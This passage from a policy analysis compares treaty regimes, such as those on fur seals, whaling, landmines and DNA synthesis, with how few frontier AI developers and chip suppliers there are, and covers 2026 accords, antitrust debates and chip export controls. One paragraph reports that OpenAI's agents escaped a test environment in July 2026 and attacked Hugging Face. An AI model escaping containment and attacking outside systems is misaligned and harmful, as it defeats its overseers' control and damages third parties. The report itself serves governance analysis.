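The database contains some of the counts needed for a proper test. Castro treated participation as an outcome, using the database's counts of states that negotiated, stayed out, caused the problem or suffered from it to help estimate what share of the relevant states joined each agreement. Researchers could use the same counts to test whether regimes do better when fewer states cause the problem.

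### Treaty membership and sanctions coalitions

*Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?* (Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues, 2013) covers 211 global environmental treaties and protocols. It counts how many countries had ratified each one by 2006 and compares treaties with and without particular provisions, allowing for how long each had been open.

| Provision | Difference in ratifications |
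|---|---|
| Specific numerical targets | −30% |
| Monitoring | No significant difference |
| Enforcement | No significant difference |
| Procedure for settling disputes | +29% |
| Assistance for all members | +79% |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% |

The negative effect of numerical targets supports the idea that demanding treaties attract fewer members, but the results for monitoring and enforcement do not. However, Bernauer and colleagues recorded only whether a treaty had such provisions, and they conceded that many may be weak. The very large effect of assistance for developing countries may also partly reflect reverse causation, since negotiators have most reason to offer money when they want many poor countries to join.

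The study treats the number of countries as the outcome, so it cannot show whether having fewer of them makes a treaty work better. Its sample also includes only treaties open to every country, which excludes deliberately small agreements such as START. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* reports that the few studies comparing regimes at their founding give little support to the claim that regimes with more members have weaker requirements.

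Daniel Drezner's 2000 study of economic sanctions comes closer to testing the effect of size. Stone and colleagues cite it as evidence that sanctions work less well when the coalition imposing them is large. Drezner blamed enforcement more than bargaining, because governments joined and then backslid unless an international organisation helped hold the coalition together. This fits Oye's worry that defectors are hard to punish in a large group. But governments may recruit more partners when they expect the target to resist, in which case large coalitions would have worse results even if size did no harm.

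### What the samples leave out

Famous regimes attract the most research. At least five of them, including those on ozone, whaling and trade in endangered species, are in both databases, so the second is not a fully independent check on the first. The databases include poor performers, such as the regime on desertification. But Breitmeier and colleagues found that the larger database gave a more favorable picture partly because it covered different cases.

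A more serious gap is that these comparisons leave out treaties that nobody managed to negotiate. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledged that some of the hardest problems may never reach the bargaining agenda, or may fail to produce a treaty. Omitting these cases could distort the results.

| | Problems with few key actors | Problems with many key actors |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 100 | 100 |
| Treaties signed | 60 | 20 |
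| Problems solved | 30 | 14 |
| Success rate among treaties | 50% | 70% |
| Success rate among all problems | 30% | 14% |

A researcher with a list of treaties would conclude that large groups do better, although small groups solved more than twice as many problems.

Successful regimes also attract members. The Montreal Protocol began with 24 countries and the European Community, and almost every state joined later. A researcher who used today's membership would record it as a success by a large group. The Nuclear Suppliers Group similarly grew from seven members to 48. It is safer to count the key actors when talks begin.

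Finally, fewness often comes with other advantages. Young defines a regime's effectiveness as

E = (actual result − result without the regime) / (best possible result − result without the regime).

Suppose a pollutant would have stayed at 100 units without a treaty, could at best have fallen to 20, and actually fell to 40. The regime scores (40 − 100) / (20 − 100) = 0.75. If a cheap substitute would have cut pollution to 50 anyway, the score is only (40 − 50) / (20 − 50) = 0.33. An industry with a few large firms may also be able to afford to develop substitutes, so researchers could attribute a reduction to the small number of firms when the substitutes caused it.

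A convincing test would start with a list of problems, including those that never led to a treaty, and compare cases that had similar stakes and substitutes but different numbers of actors. In the meantime, small comparisons can separate some of the causes.

### Fur seals and whales

Seals and whales are useful to compare because in both cases a few states hunted slow-breeding animals at sea. North Pacific fur seals breed on a few islands, which belonged mainly to the United States and Russia. Canadian and Japanese crews shot them in open water, where they killed many nursing females and lost animals that sank. An arbitration in 1893 led to limits on American and British (including Canadian) sealers, but it did not bind Japanese crews, who expanded their hunt. By 1910 the main herd had fallen from perhaps two million to a few hundred thousand.

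In 1911 the United States, Russia, Japan and Britain (acting for Canada) banned sealing at sea. Canada and Japan each received 15 percent of the skins that the Americans and Russians took on land, where hunters could select surplus males. The four countries also banned imports of skins taken at sea. The American herd grew to well over a million seals by the 1940s. Japan withdrew in 1941, and a later version of the treaty lapsed in 1984 after the US Senate did not approve an extension. Young lists the regime among those that succeeded and then declined.

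The small number of parties probably helped here. At 15 percent each, seven sealing nations would have claimed more than the whole harvest, though they might have settled for less. But the payments were possible only because the seals came ashore on islands whose owners could control the hunt.

By the late 1950s only five countries still sent whaling factory fleets to the Antarctic: Norway, Britain, Japan, the Soviet Union and the Netherlands. Their annual limit was about 15,000 "blue whale units", with one blue whale equal to two fin whales or six sei whales. Until 1962 they had no agreement on dividing this limit, so each fleet raced to catch as many whales as possible before the season closed. Norway and the Netherlands left the international whaling convention for a time in 1959 while the five countries argued over shares. By the early 1970s Antarctic blue whales had fallen to less than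 1 percent of their original number.

Four states saved the seals and five failed to save the whales, so the number of states can't explain the difference. The economics of whaling were less favorable to conservation. In 1973 the mathematician Colin Clark pointed out that even a sole owner might hunt a slow-breeding species to extinction. If a stock of whales worth $100 million grows by 4 percent a year, the owner can take $4 million annually without shrinking it. Killing them all and investing the money at 8 percent would bring $8 million a year. The calculation leaves out the rising cost of finding the last whales, but it shows why fewer fleets might not have saved them.

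The International Whaling Commission did not vote to suspend commercial whaling until 1982, after many countries that did not hunt whales had joined. Adding members led to a stricter rule in this case, although by then whaling was a much smaller business and members could still exempt themselves by objecting.

### Landmines and DNA synthesis

More than 50 countries had made anti-personnel landmines by the 1990s, so a theory that governance is easier with fewer key actors would predict difficulty. In 1996 Canada invited governments to negotiate a ban outside the existing UN talks, where consensus rules gave each participant a veto. In December 1997, 122 countries signed the resulting treaty. About 40 producing countries have since stopped making the mines, legal trade has almost ended, and treaty members have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines.

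Joining the ban was easier for most of its members because they could do without mines. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined. In 2025 Finland, Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice that they would leave because they feared a Russian attack. The number of possible producers had barely changed, but mines had become more valuable to these five countries. The treaty shows that many producers can give up a weapon, but it is weaker evidence about whether they would give up one they thought they needed.

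DNA synthesis has the opposite structure. Laboratories order custom-made DNA from specialised companies, and someone could use such orders to build a dangerous virus. In 2009 several companies formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members check customers and compare orders with the genes of known pathogens. The consortium says its members have about 80 percent of the world's commercial capacity. They adopted these checks without a treaty, partly because an accident or attack could expose the whole industry to lawsuits and stricter rules.

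But 80 percent coverage does little to stop a determined buyer who can find a supplier in the other 20 percent. Nobody knows whether screening has ever stopped an attack, and it can fail even at companies that do it. In a 2023 test by Massachusetts Institute of Technology researchers, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus.

Benchtop machines that let a laboratory make its own DNA could weaken this chokepoint further. So far, most make only short strands. If they improve, the sources of DNA to oversee will grow from dozens of companies to thousands of machines. Regulators could then require manufacturers to build screening into the machines, much as China moved upstream from foam workshops to the producers of carbon tetrachloride.

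### The historical cases side by side

| Case | Key actors and unit | What happened | Strongest rival explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFCs | Few: about half a dozen major producers | Near-complete phase-out | Large benefits and affordable substitutes |
| Methyl bromide | Few: three main producers | Slow phase-out with many exemptions | No single substitute |
| Illegal CFC-11 | Many: hidden plants and foam workshops | Emissions rose, then fell after exposure | CFC-11 was cheaper than legal alternatives |
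| HFC-23 | Few: large chemical plants | Emissions far above reported levels | Burning it costs money and earns nothing |
| US–Soviet arms control | Few: two states | No limits for 25 years, then limits and later deep cuts | Rough parity and satellite monitoring |
| Nuclear supply | Few: seven exporting states at first | Few new nuclear powers | Weak demand and American protection |
| Outer Space Treaty | Few: two leading launching states | No known nuclear weapons stationed in orbit | Such weapons had little military use |
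| Moon Agreement | Few: two states able to land there | Neither ratified it | They would have had to share profits |
| Orbital debris | Many: satellite operators, though one dominates | Voluntary rules with uneven compliance | Disposal is cheap in some orbits and costly in others |
| Leaded petrol | Few: one main additive supplier and its owners | Decades of delay, then a phase-out | Carmakers came to need unleaded petrol |
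| Cigarettes | Few: a handful of companies | Decades of delay | Many voters smoked, and tobacco states resisted |
| Fur seals | Few: four states | The herd recovered | Seals bred on islands that states controlled |
| Whaling | Few: five states with Antarctic fleets by the late 1950s | Blue whales nearly disappeared | Whales breed too slowly to reward restraint |
| Landmines | Many: more than 50 producing states | Most producers stopped | Most members could do without mines |
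| DNA synthesis | Few: companies with about 80% of capacity | Voluntary screening with gaps | Companies fear lawsuits and stricter rules |

Twelve of the fifteen cases had few key actors, and their results range from a near-complete phase-out to the near-extinction of a species. Having few key actors is therefore not enough to make a regime succeed. The three cases with many actors are too few to estimate how often large groups fail, though the landmine case shows that they don't always fail. Across the cases, most rival explanations concern either what the key actors would lose by accepting a rule or whether anyone could see them break it.

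Young similarly concludes from his review of the wider literature that a regime needs a coalition of influential states to start it and push it forward, but does not need a dominant state. He also recommends making the supporting coalition as large as possible, because regimes depend on their members to carry out the rules. That conflicts with Naím's advice to invite the smallest effective group, unless the small group only starts the work and others join later.

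### How studies of AI use these precedents

Studies that draw lessons for AI from older agreements treat the number of actors differently. *The Tragedy of Productivity* gives it as one reason for pessimism about coordination on AI. Wasil and colleagues compared five security agreements and drew lessons about verification, the distribution of votes, secrecy, technological change and shared benefits. None of their main lessons concerned the number of parties, although their cases ranged from two parties in the START treaties to 193 in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

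A count of parties would have misled them anyway. The United States and Russia held more than nine-tenths of the declared chemical weapons, so two key actors did most of the destruction in a regime of 193 members. They also studied only agreements that were reached, five in all, and left out failed negotiations such as the one over the Baruch Plan, so their method can suggest how to design an AI agreement but not how likely governments are to reach one.

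Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, pay more attention to size and compare two rounds of trade talks. In 1947, 19 countries took 8 months to cut tariffs by 26 percent, while the round that began in 1986 took 125 parties 91 months to cut them by 38 percent. The later round also covered new subjects such as services and patents, so the number of parties was not the only cause of delay. The larger group also agreed on a deeper percentage cut, which counts against the claim by Cihon and colleagues that every multilateral agreement must trade breadth against depth.

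They also warn that talks on a new technology tend to be slow when a few states have much more at stake, or know much more about it, than the rest, and they think AI fits this pattern. So although concentration leaves fewer governments to persuade, it could also make them harder to persuade, because they have more to lose from a common rule.

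## Frontier AI developers: how few they are and for how long

Whether AI belongs with the concentrated cases depends on how many companies can build the models that governments worry about. A *frontier developer* is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability of the time. Nobody keeps an official list, and the number depends on how close to the top a company's models must be for it to count.

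### How many there are

*Artificial Intelligence markets*, an OECD policy brief, gives the widest recent count. In April 2026, 47 developers were working on language models for tasks such as reasoning and coding, up from 9 in January 2024. Far fewer had reached what the brief calls the "AI Economic Frontier", meaning that they offered the best performance available at some price. That number rose from two to eight in three years.

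The count of eight may overstate how many companies are near the highest capability, because a developer can reach this frontier with a cheap model of middling ability. Subscribers who sued the leading American developers in September 2026 named four: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. The same four signed a White House accord on AI safety that month, along with Meta and the chip designer Nvidia.

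| What is counted | Number | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of language models for reasoning, coding and similar tasks | 47 | April 2026 |
| Developers with the best performance at some price | 8 | April 2026 |
| Companies that signed the White House accord | 6 | September 2026 |
| American developers named in the lawsuit | 4 | September 2026 |
| Countries that produce nearly all leading models | 2 | 2026 |

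Market shares are hard to find, as the OECD acknowledges, so nobody can calculate a reliable HHI. The effective number of developers on the OECD's frontier is at most eight, and lower if a few of them have most of the customers.

### Why the lead keeps changing

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after its release in March 2023, according to the July issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). No model has led for nearly as long since. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed 17 times since February 2024 and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

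Some of these changes were between models from the same company. Epoch AI's list of reasoning models that set new records from September 2024 onward begins with o1-mini, o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o3-pro. The lead changed four times in that sequence, but only twice between companies, from OpenAI to Google and back.

Some changes may also be too small to mean much. In data through December 2025, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 (uncertainty range 151.5 to 159.4) and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0 (148.8 to 157.2). These ranges overlap, so either could have been the better model.

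A small group can produce this turnover without any newcomers. Suppose four companies each release one model a year, three months apart, and each company improves by 14 points a year, which is Epoch AI's estimate of how fast the highest score has risen since September 2024. Each new model then beats the current leader by 3.5 points and leads until the next release. The lead changes four times a year, but always among the same four companies, because high costs keep others out.

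Turnover therefore shows that no member of the group has much time to spare, not that the field is open to new entrants. A company that is seven weeks ahead and stops for three months will probably fall behind, so slowing down alone hurts its position even though it has few rivals to negotiate with.

### Chinese and open-weight models

Epoch AI found that American developers made every model that led its index from 2023 to late 2025. Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to 14 months. A treaty could therefore have as few as two key actors, the American and Chinese governments, provided that both can control their companies.

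Many Chinese developers publish *open-weight* models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. The June issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) puts the best open-weight models about four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026, a slightly wider gap than in October 2025. The average score difference was 8 points, which would take nearly seven months to gain at 14 points a year. The lag therefore depends on how one measures it, and four to seven months is a safer summary than four. Test scores may also overstate the abilities of open-weight models if their developers train with the tests in mind.

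Because the lag is short, leakage could undermine an agreement among the leaders. If American companies stopped improving their closed models for a year and everyone else kept the same pace, open-weight models would overtake them well before the year was out. But followers may depend on the leaders' progress, because they can copy published methods and train on stronger models' answers. If so, they would slow down as they caught up. Nobody has observed a pause long enough to show which would happen.

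### What keeps the group small

Money is the most obvious barrier to entry. The five largest US technology firms spent $400 billion on capital investment in 2025, and the OECD cites a forecast of $660 billion for 2026. Training a frontier model also requires large data centres and specialised staff, both of which are scarce. Developers with many users can learn from how people use their models, which helps them attract more users.

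The largest companies have also been expanding into each other's businesses. *Global giants in the AI supply chain* (Frost, Rishabh and Shreeti, 2026) divides the industry into five layers: computing hardware, infrastructure such as data centres, data, models and applications. In the early 2000s the big listed American firms each worked in about two of these layers on average, and they now work in three or four. They also took part in nearly 70 percent of recent investment deals involving makers of AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic sell little computing power but are building their own supply through partnerships. Because the largest companies work in several layers, a newcomer may have to rent its computers from a competitor.

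AI itself could widen the gap. If models speed up their developers' research, the company with the best model improves fastest. It can also keep that model for its own use before selling it. The OECD lists self-improving models and selective access to the most capable models among the threats to competition. The advantage might stay small if rivals' models are only weeks behind, because those models would speed up research almost as much.

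Frost and colleagues cite research on how innovative industries tend to begin with fierce competition, after which many firms leave and a few dominate. If AI follows this pattern, the number of developers, which rose from two to eight, could fall again.

### How others catch up

Training a model of a given ability gets cheaper as researchers find better methods and the price of computing power falls. Employees who change jobs take what they know with them. A rival can also train its model to imitate a stronger model's answers, which saves some of the work of discovering how to produce them.

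Open-weight release and theft spread capability more completely, because the recipient gets a finished model without paying to train it. Soviet spies shortened the American nuclear monopoly by passing on designs, but the Soviet Union still had to make the plutonium. Someone who steals a model's parameters needs only enough computers to run it. The developer can't take back a model once it has been stolen or published.

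### Staying at the frontier and reaching a fixed level

These forces can keep the number of frontier developers small while many more companies reach the level where the frontier used to be. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train today. Write E for the yearly improvement in training efficiency and H for the yearly improvement in how much computing a dollar buys. The cost of training an equally capable model falls by a factor of E × H each year, so the time until it costs $10 million, a hundredth as much, is

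years = ln 100 / ln(E × H).

If efficiency improves threefold a year and computing power per dollar grows 1.4-fold, the cost falls by a factor of 4.2 each year. It would fall from $1 billion to $238 million after one year, $57 million after two and $10 million after about 3.2.

| Efficiency gain per year | Hardware gain per year | Combined gain | Years until $1 billion becomes $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
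| 2-fold | 1.4-fold | 2.8-fold | 4.5 |
| 3-fold | none | 3-fold | 4.2 |
| 3-fold | 1.4-fold | 4.2-fold | 3.2 |
| 6-fold | 1.4-fold | 8.4-fold | 2.2 |

Both rates are uncertain. Researchers have to infer efficiency gains by comparing models of different ages, and developers often keep their methods and spending secret. Some improvements may work only in very large training runs, so they would not help a small company. The hardware rate assumes buyers can get chips at steadily better value, but a shortage or an export ban could stop that for years. The formula also leaves out salaries and failed experiments.

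The price of using AI models has fallen more slowly than the example assumes. The OECD's quality-adjusted price index fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, or by roughly half each year. At that rate, a hundredfold fall would take about six and a half years. Prices are an imperfect guide to training costs because they include profit margins and the cost of running the models, but their slower fall is a reason not to treat 3.2 years as a forecast.

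If the largest training budgets meanwhile grew as fast as the technology firms' capital spending is expected to grow in 2026, a $1 billion budget would reach about $5 billion after 3.2 years. Staying at the frontier would then cost 500 times as much as matching today's best model. Dozens of companies could afford to train a model as good as today's best, but there might still be only six or eight frontier developers.

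If only the most capable models are dangerous, a regime can keep dealing with the same few companies. But if a model is dangerous once it can, for example, help someone make a virus, more companies will be able to build a dangerous one each year. Open-weight release could cut the time before others have the capability from years to months, since they would not have to train anything. Frontier developers could use that time to prepare defences, such as fixing software flaws before weaker models can find them, but they can't keep the capability to themselves indefinitely.

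### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, executives of the six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for AI). The accord is voluntary and one page long. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the companies agreed to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check those controls, use outside auditors, and have their boards review compliance.

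Officials and the companies set dates later, on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to hold the first board reviews by the same date.

The accord was easier to arrange because the group was small. Six executives could meet the president on one day, and nobody had to wait for dozens of smaller firms. But the accord does not limit what the companies may build or how fast. Large companies also have commercial reasons to monitor their models, so they might have done some of what they promised anyway. With external auditors, the accord could change the companies' behavior more, depending on what the auditors are allowed to see and publish. Open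 Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026) reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

### Pledges to slow down

The companies had already discussed going further. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI paused some training and work on its next model, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. So a developer can restrain itself without waiting for its rivals, at least after an embarrassing incident.

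On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the industry to slow down until safety research could catch up. As a first step, he proposed placing independent evaluators inside the companies, with access similar to an employee's. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic committed to this step and that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. Neither company needs a rival's consent to admit evaluators, and doing so is a small burden compared with delaying training.

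Coordinated slowing is harder, because each company's choice depends on what the others do. In February 2026 Anthropic changed its commitment to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor, a news site, reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Since the leading model has typically stayed ahead for about seven weeks, a developer may seldom have a significant lead. Senior employees at several developers acknowledged this competitive pressure in a joint statement in July, and asked governments to support a worldwide effort to slow the automation of AI research.

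This is the free-rider problem with very few players. Barrett's model suggests that a handful of parties should be able to sustain a joint slowdown, but each would have to be able to check whether the others were complying, and the law would have to allow the agreement.

### Competition law

In the United States, the Sherman Act bars competitors from agreeing to restrict output. Holland & Knight warns that courts could treat an agreement to slow AI development as such a restriction. A law that protects some joint research would only partly shield developers from this risk. Amodei therefore asked for an antitrust waiver so that rival developers could discuss limits on the pace of development. *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours.

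Six days after the essay appeared, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They want to represent all paying users of the companies' chatbots. According to The Indian Express' *Sued for seeking 'safer AI'*, the subscribers accept that any one company may decide to slow down. They allege that the four companies agreed to do it together, which could leave customers paying the same price for fewer improvements. The court will have to consider whether public statements of support amount to an agreement.

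Enforcement officials have been sceptical of a waiver. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading developers from competitors. Stanley Woodward, head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law left room for safety work and offered to meet any developer with a concern.

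That offer may be enough for some kinds of cooperation. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cites a 2014 policy statement in which the two agencies reassured companies that they could share technical information about cyberattacks. Developers could probably warn each other about a dangerous flaw on the same basis. But the statement does not cover agreements about how fast to develop products or when to release them, which a slowdown would require.

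Lawyers disagree about how courts should judge such an agreement. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge said in Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* that the companies had described their plan badly, because competition economists look first at whether output falls. They could instead have worked on common safety tests and let slower releases follow. David Lawrence, a former policy director of the antitrust division, argued that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output in the end, so the law should allow them. Courts may find that argument hard to assess, since they would have to weigh a delay that is certain against a disaster that might never happen.

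Carmakers that had worked together on cleaner exhausts also agreed not to do better than the law required, and the European Commission fined them about $1 billion. Regulators therefore have some reason for caution when AI companies meet to discuss safety, because the companies could likewise settle on the weakest standard that all of them find convenient.

A government could reduce this risk by setting the limit itself and requiring the companies to follow it. It could also supervise their talks and require them to publish the results. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, oppose an exemption and call the request for one "a ruse", but propose a structure for safety talks. The question was still open in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors whether existing principles were enough.

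### Lobbying for rules and against them

The developers do not lobby as a bloc, and neither did the cigarette companies over the 2009 tobacco law. Leaders of four American developers supported some form of pacing. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not, and argued that developers already have a strong incentive to correct their models because customers won't buy a dangerous product. That argument is weaker when a model harms someone other than the customer, such as the victim of a cyberattack. Meta did sign the accord, which was less demanding.

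Smaller companies suspect the leaders' motives. The French developer Mistral said that some established companies were pushing for regulation "designed to favour them over competitors". David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the request for an exemption a pretext for building a cartel. Stigler would have expected the leaders to want rules that keep others out. Bergmayer also offered a less calculating motive, that companies preparing to sell shares to the public may simply be cautious. Anthropic and OpenAI had both filed confidentially to do so.

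Whether a rule protects the leading developers from competition depends partly on whom it covers. A $5 million audit would add 0.5 percent to a $1 billion training budget but 50 percent to a $10 million one. A rule that applied only to the largest training runs would spare small companies, but it would also miss them once they could train dangerously capable models cheaply. A rule based on capability would cover those companies, but complying would cost them proportionally more. So Mistral could be right about a rule's effect on competition even where the rule is justified, and a government could reduce that effect by paying for small companies' audits.

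### Talks between Washington and Beijing

An agreement among American companies leaves out the Chinese developers, who are a few months behind them. In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel to warn each other about serious AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). On 10 November the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he also expected the two governments to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. He warned against "illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

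The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the next day that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Xi's remarks were more general. Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, reports in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) that he called for coordination against safety risks and said that AI must remain under human control.

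None of these steps slows either country's AI development. An incident channel, like advance notice of missile tests, is useful even between rivals who intend to keep racing. The promise about military decisions is more demanding, but it would be hard to verify because an outsider cannot easily tell whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or just approved it.

The United States and China are still in conflict, even though they are the only two governments negotiating. Three days before the summit, the United States restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and China objected. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that disputes over chips and export controls remain unresolved and that another meeting is expected in Miami in December. The United States is trying to preserve its lead while asking for cooperation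 on safety. China may see a proposal to slow down as an attempt to keep it in second place, much as a freeze on missiles in the early 1960s would have kept the Soviet Union behind.

### The danger of control by a few

A regime that relied on concentration would have a reason to preserve it, and many people consider that concentration dangerous in itself. Before the current proposals existed, Aguirre (2024) wrote in *On Labs and Fabs* that a more concentrated industry could agree on standards more easily and might race less, but could also collude and accumulate power.

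Economic power is the more familiar part of the problem. Frost and colleagues note that a handful of companies can already influence how much economies invest, the direction of research and the terms on which others get essential inputs. The OECD adds that countries without their own AI industry could face higher prices or lose access to services they depend on. A developer that reserves its best model for chosen customers could decide which banks or software companies do well.

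A more serious risk may be that advanced AI concentrates political power. If it can do the work of many officials, soldiers or researchers, whoever controls it needs the cooperation of fewer people, and the people it replaces can no longer refuse an illegal order. Having only a few developers makes the industry easier to regulate, but it could also let a dishonest government quickly take control of all the leading models.

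Adding developers would give the public more alternatives if one company abused its position, but it would also give more companies the chance to release something dangerous. Which risk is greater depends on what the models can do. Competition gives better protection if the models mostly confer wealth and influence, but even a few dozen independent holders might be too many if one careless user could cause a catastrophe.

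Governments could license a small number of developers and still let several independent auditors, courts and legislatures oversee them. The accord takes a small step in that direction by requiring outside auditors, though each company hires its own.

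## AI chip supply: where it is concentrated and for how long

Most frontier AI developers depend on the same few suppliers for their chips, so some proposals for governing AI start with the hardware. Officials can also count chips and find large data centres, whereas anyone who obtains a model's parameters can copy them in secret.

### From lithography machine to data centre

A lithography machine uses light to print circuits onto silicon, and the most advanced chips need machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Fabricators such as TSMC, in Taiwan, use these machines to make processors that companies such as Nvidia design. Each processor then goes into a package with stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data fast enough to keep the processor working. Data centre owners install thousands of the finished chips.

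Most of the estimates in the last column come from a comparison of Nvidia and its Chinese rival Huawei by Epoch AI.

| Stage | Main suppliers | Leader's share | Where Chinese rivals stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | Probably no machine of their own until after 2030 |
| Fabrication of advanced chips | TSMC, Samsung, Intel | TSMC: roughly 70% of all contract chipmaking in 2025 | SMIC fits half as many transistors into the same area, and probably still will in 2030 |
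| HBM | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | SK Hynix: more than half in 2025 | Two generations behind, but expanding quickly |
| AI chip design | Nvidia, Google with Broadcom, AMD, Amazon | Nvidia: probably under 75% in 2026 | Huawei is three to four years behind |
| Data centres | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | The five together: 71% at the end of 2025 | Quick to build for anyone with chips and power |

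Nvidia's share of the market depends on which chips are counted. The OECD cites 90 percent for 2023, but only for graphics processors, which excludes the chips Google designs for itself. Researchers compare chips in *H100-equivalents*, where one unit is the computing power of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts shipments of Google's chips at 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. Nvidia should ship about 23 million in all of 2026, an average of 5.75 million a quarter. On those figures, Google has about 26 percent of the two companies' combined total, so Nvidia has less than three-quarters of the whole market.

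The measured concentration of data centres depends on whether one counts owners or countries. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts the share of the five American companies at 71 percent. Equal shares would add 5 × 0.142² = 0.10 to the HHI and unequal shares would add more, so the effective number of owners is at most ten. By country, 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, so the HHI is at least 0.72² + 0.10² = 0.53 and the effective number of countries is less than two.

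### What makes a stage usable

A stage with few suppliers is useful to a regime only if buyers lack a substitute, newcomers need years to enter, officials can trace the goods, and some government is able and willing to direct the suppliers.

| Stage | Substitute | Entry | Tracing | Government with control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines | Older machines, at higher cost | Very slow | Easy: huge machines, sold a few dozen a year | The Netherlands, under American pressure |
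| Fabrication | SMIC, for weaker chips | Very slow | Harder: customers can hide who the chips are for | Taiwan, and the United States through rules on American technology |
| HBM | Slower memory, for some tasks | Several years | Hard: small parts | South Korea and the United States |
| Chip design | Huawei's chips, with weaker software | Several years | Hard once the first buyer has them | The United States |
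| Data centres | Renting somewhere else | Fast | Easy for large ones | The host country |

ASML comes closest to passing every part of the test. Aguirre considers its alliance with TSMC, Samsung and Intel essential to developing EUV, so a newcomer would need partners as well as engineers. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell an EUV machine to China, but SMIC can still make useful chips with older machines by printing each layer in several passes. Withholding machines also takes years to limit what a country can manufacture, and it doesn't affect chips from factories that already have the machines.

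HBM has three suppliers instead of one, yet it currently limits Huawei's production the most. The United States restricted HBM sales to China in December 2024, in a rule that also covered some foreign-made goods, according to Covington's *U.S. Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024). Chinese companies had already stockpiled more than 10 million stacks, enough for one to two million of Huawei's chips. Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. By that estimate, the control took nearly two years to have its full effect, and Chinese memory makers used the time to expand.

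Export controls on chip fabrication were easier to evade than the industry's concentration suggests. US rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei, but a teardown of Huawei's best chip of 2025 found processors that TSMC had made. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, responded with new checks for fabricators and packaging companies in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). It can impose such checks because there are so few fabricators, but they work only if the fabricator finds out who its customer really is.

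Data centres have far more owners than the other stages have suppliers, but they may be the best place to monitor what developers do, because a government that wants to check on companies that already have chips has to look where the chips are running. To slow a newcomer, a government should focus on HBM and lithography instead.

### Washington keeps changing the rules

| Date | US action |
|---|---|
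| October 2022 | Requires licences to sell advanced AI chips to China |
| Late 2023 | Tightens the limits and extends them to Chinese-owned companies abroad |
| December 2024 | Restricts HBM and more chipmaking tools |
| January 2025 | Adopts quotas for most countries (the AI Diffusion Rule) but never enforces them |
| April 2025 | Requires a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for China, then relents in July |
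| January 2026 | Agrees to consider sales of the stronger H200 case by case |
| November 2026 | Restricts remote access and adds licences for five more countries |

The US government's willingness to restrict chip sales to China has been a bigger problem than its ability to do so. Until January 2026, its default was to refuse licences for the H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) dropped that default for sales that meet certain conditions, including a cap on volume. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* cites an estimate that the cap would allow sales of about 900,000 H200s. An H200 is about as fast as an H100 at computation, and Huawei's entire output for 2026 is about 880,000 H100-equivalents, so a single licensing decision could give China as much computing power as its leading chip designer produces in a year. The government also planned to take 25 percent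 of the proceeds, which gives it a reason to approve sales.

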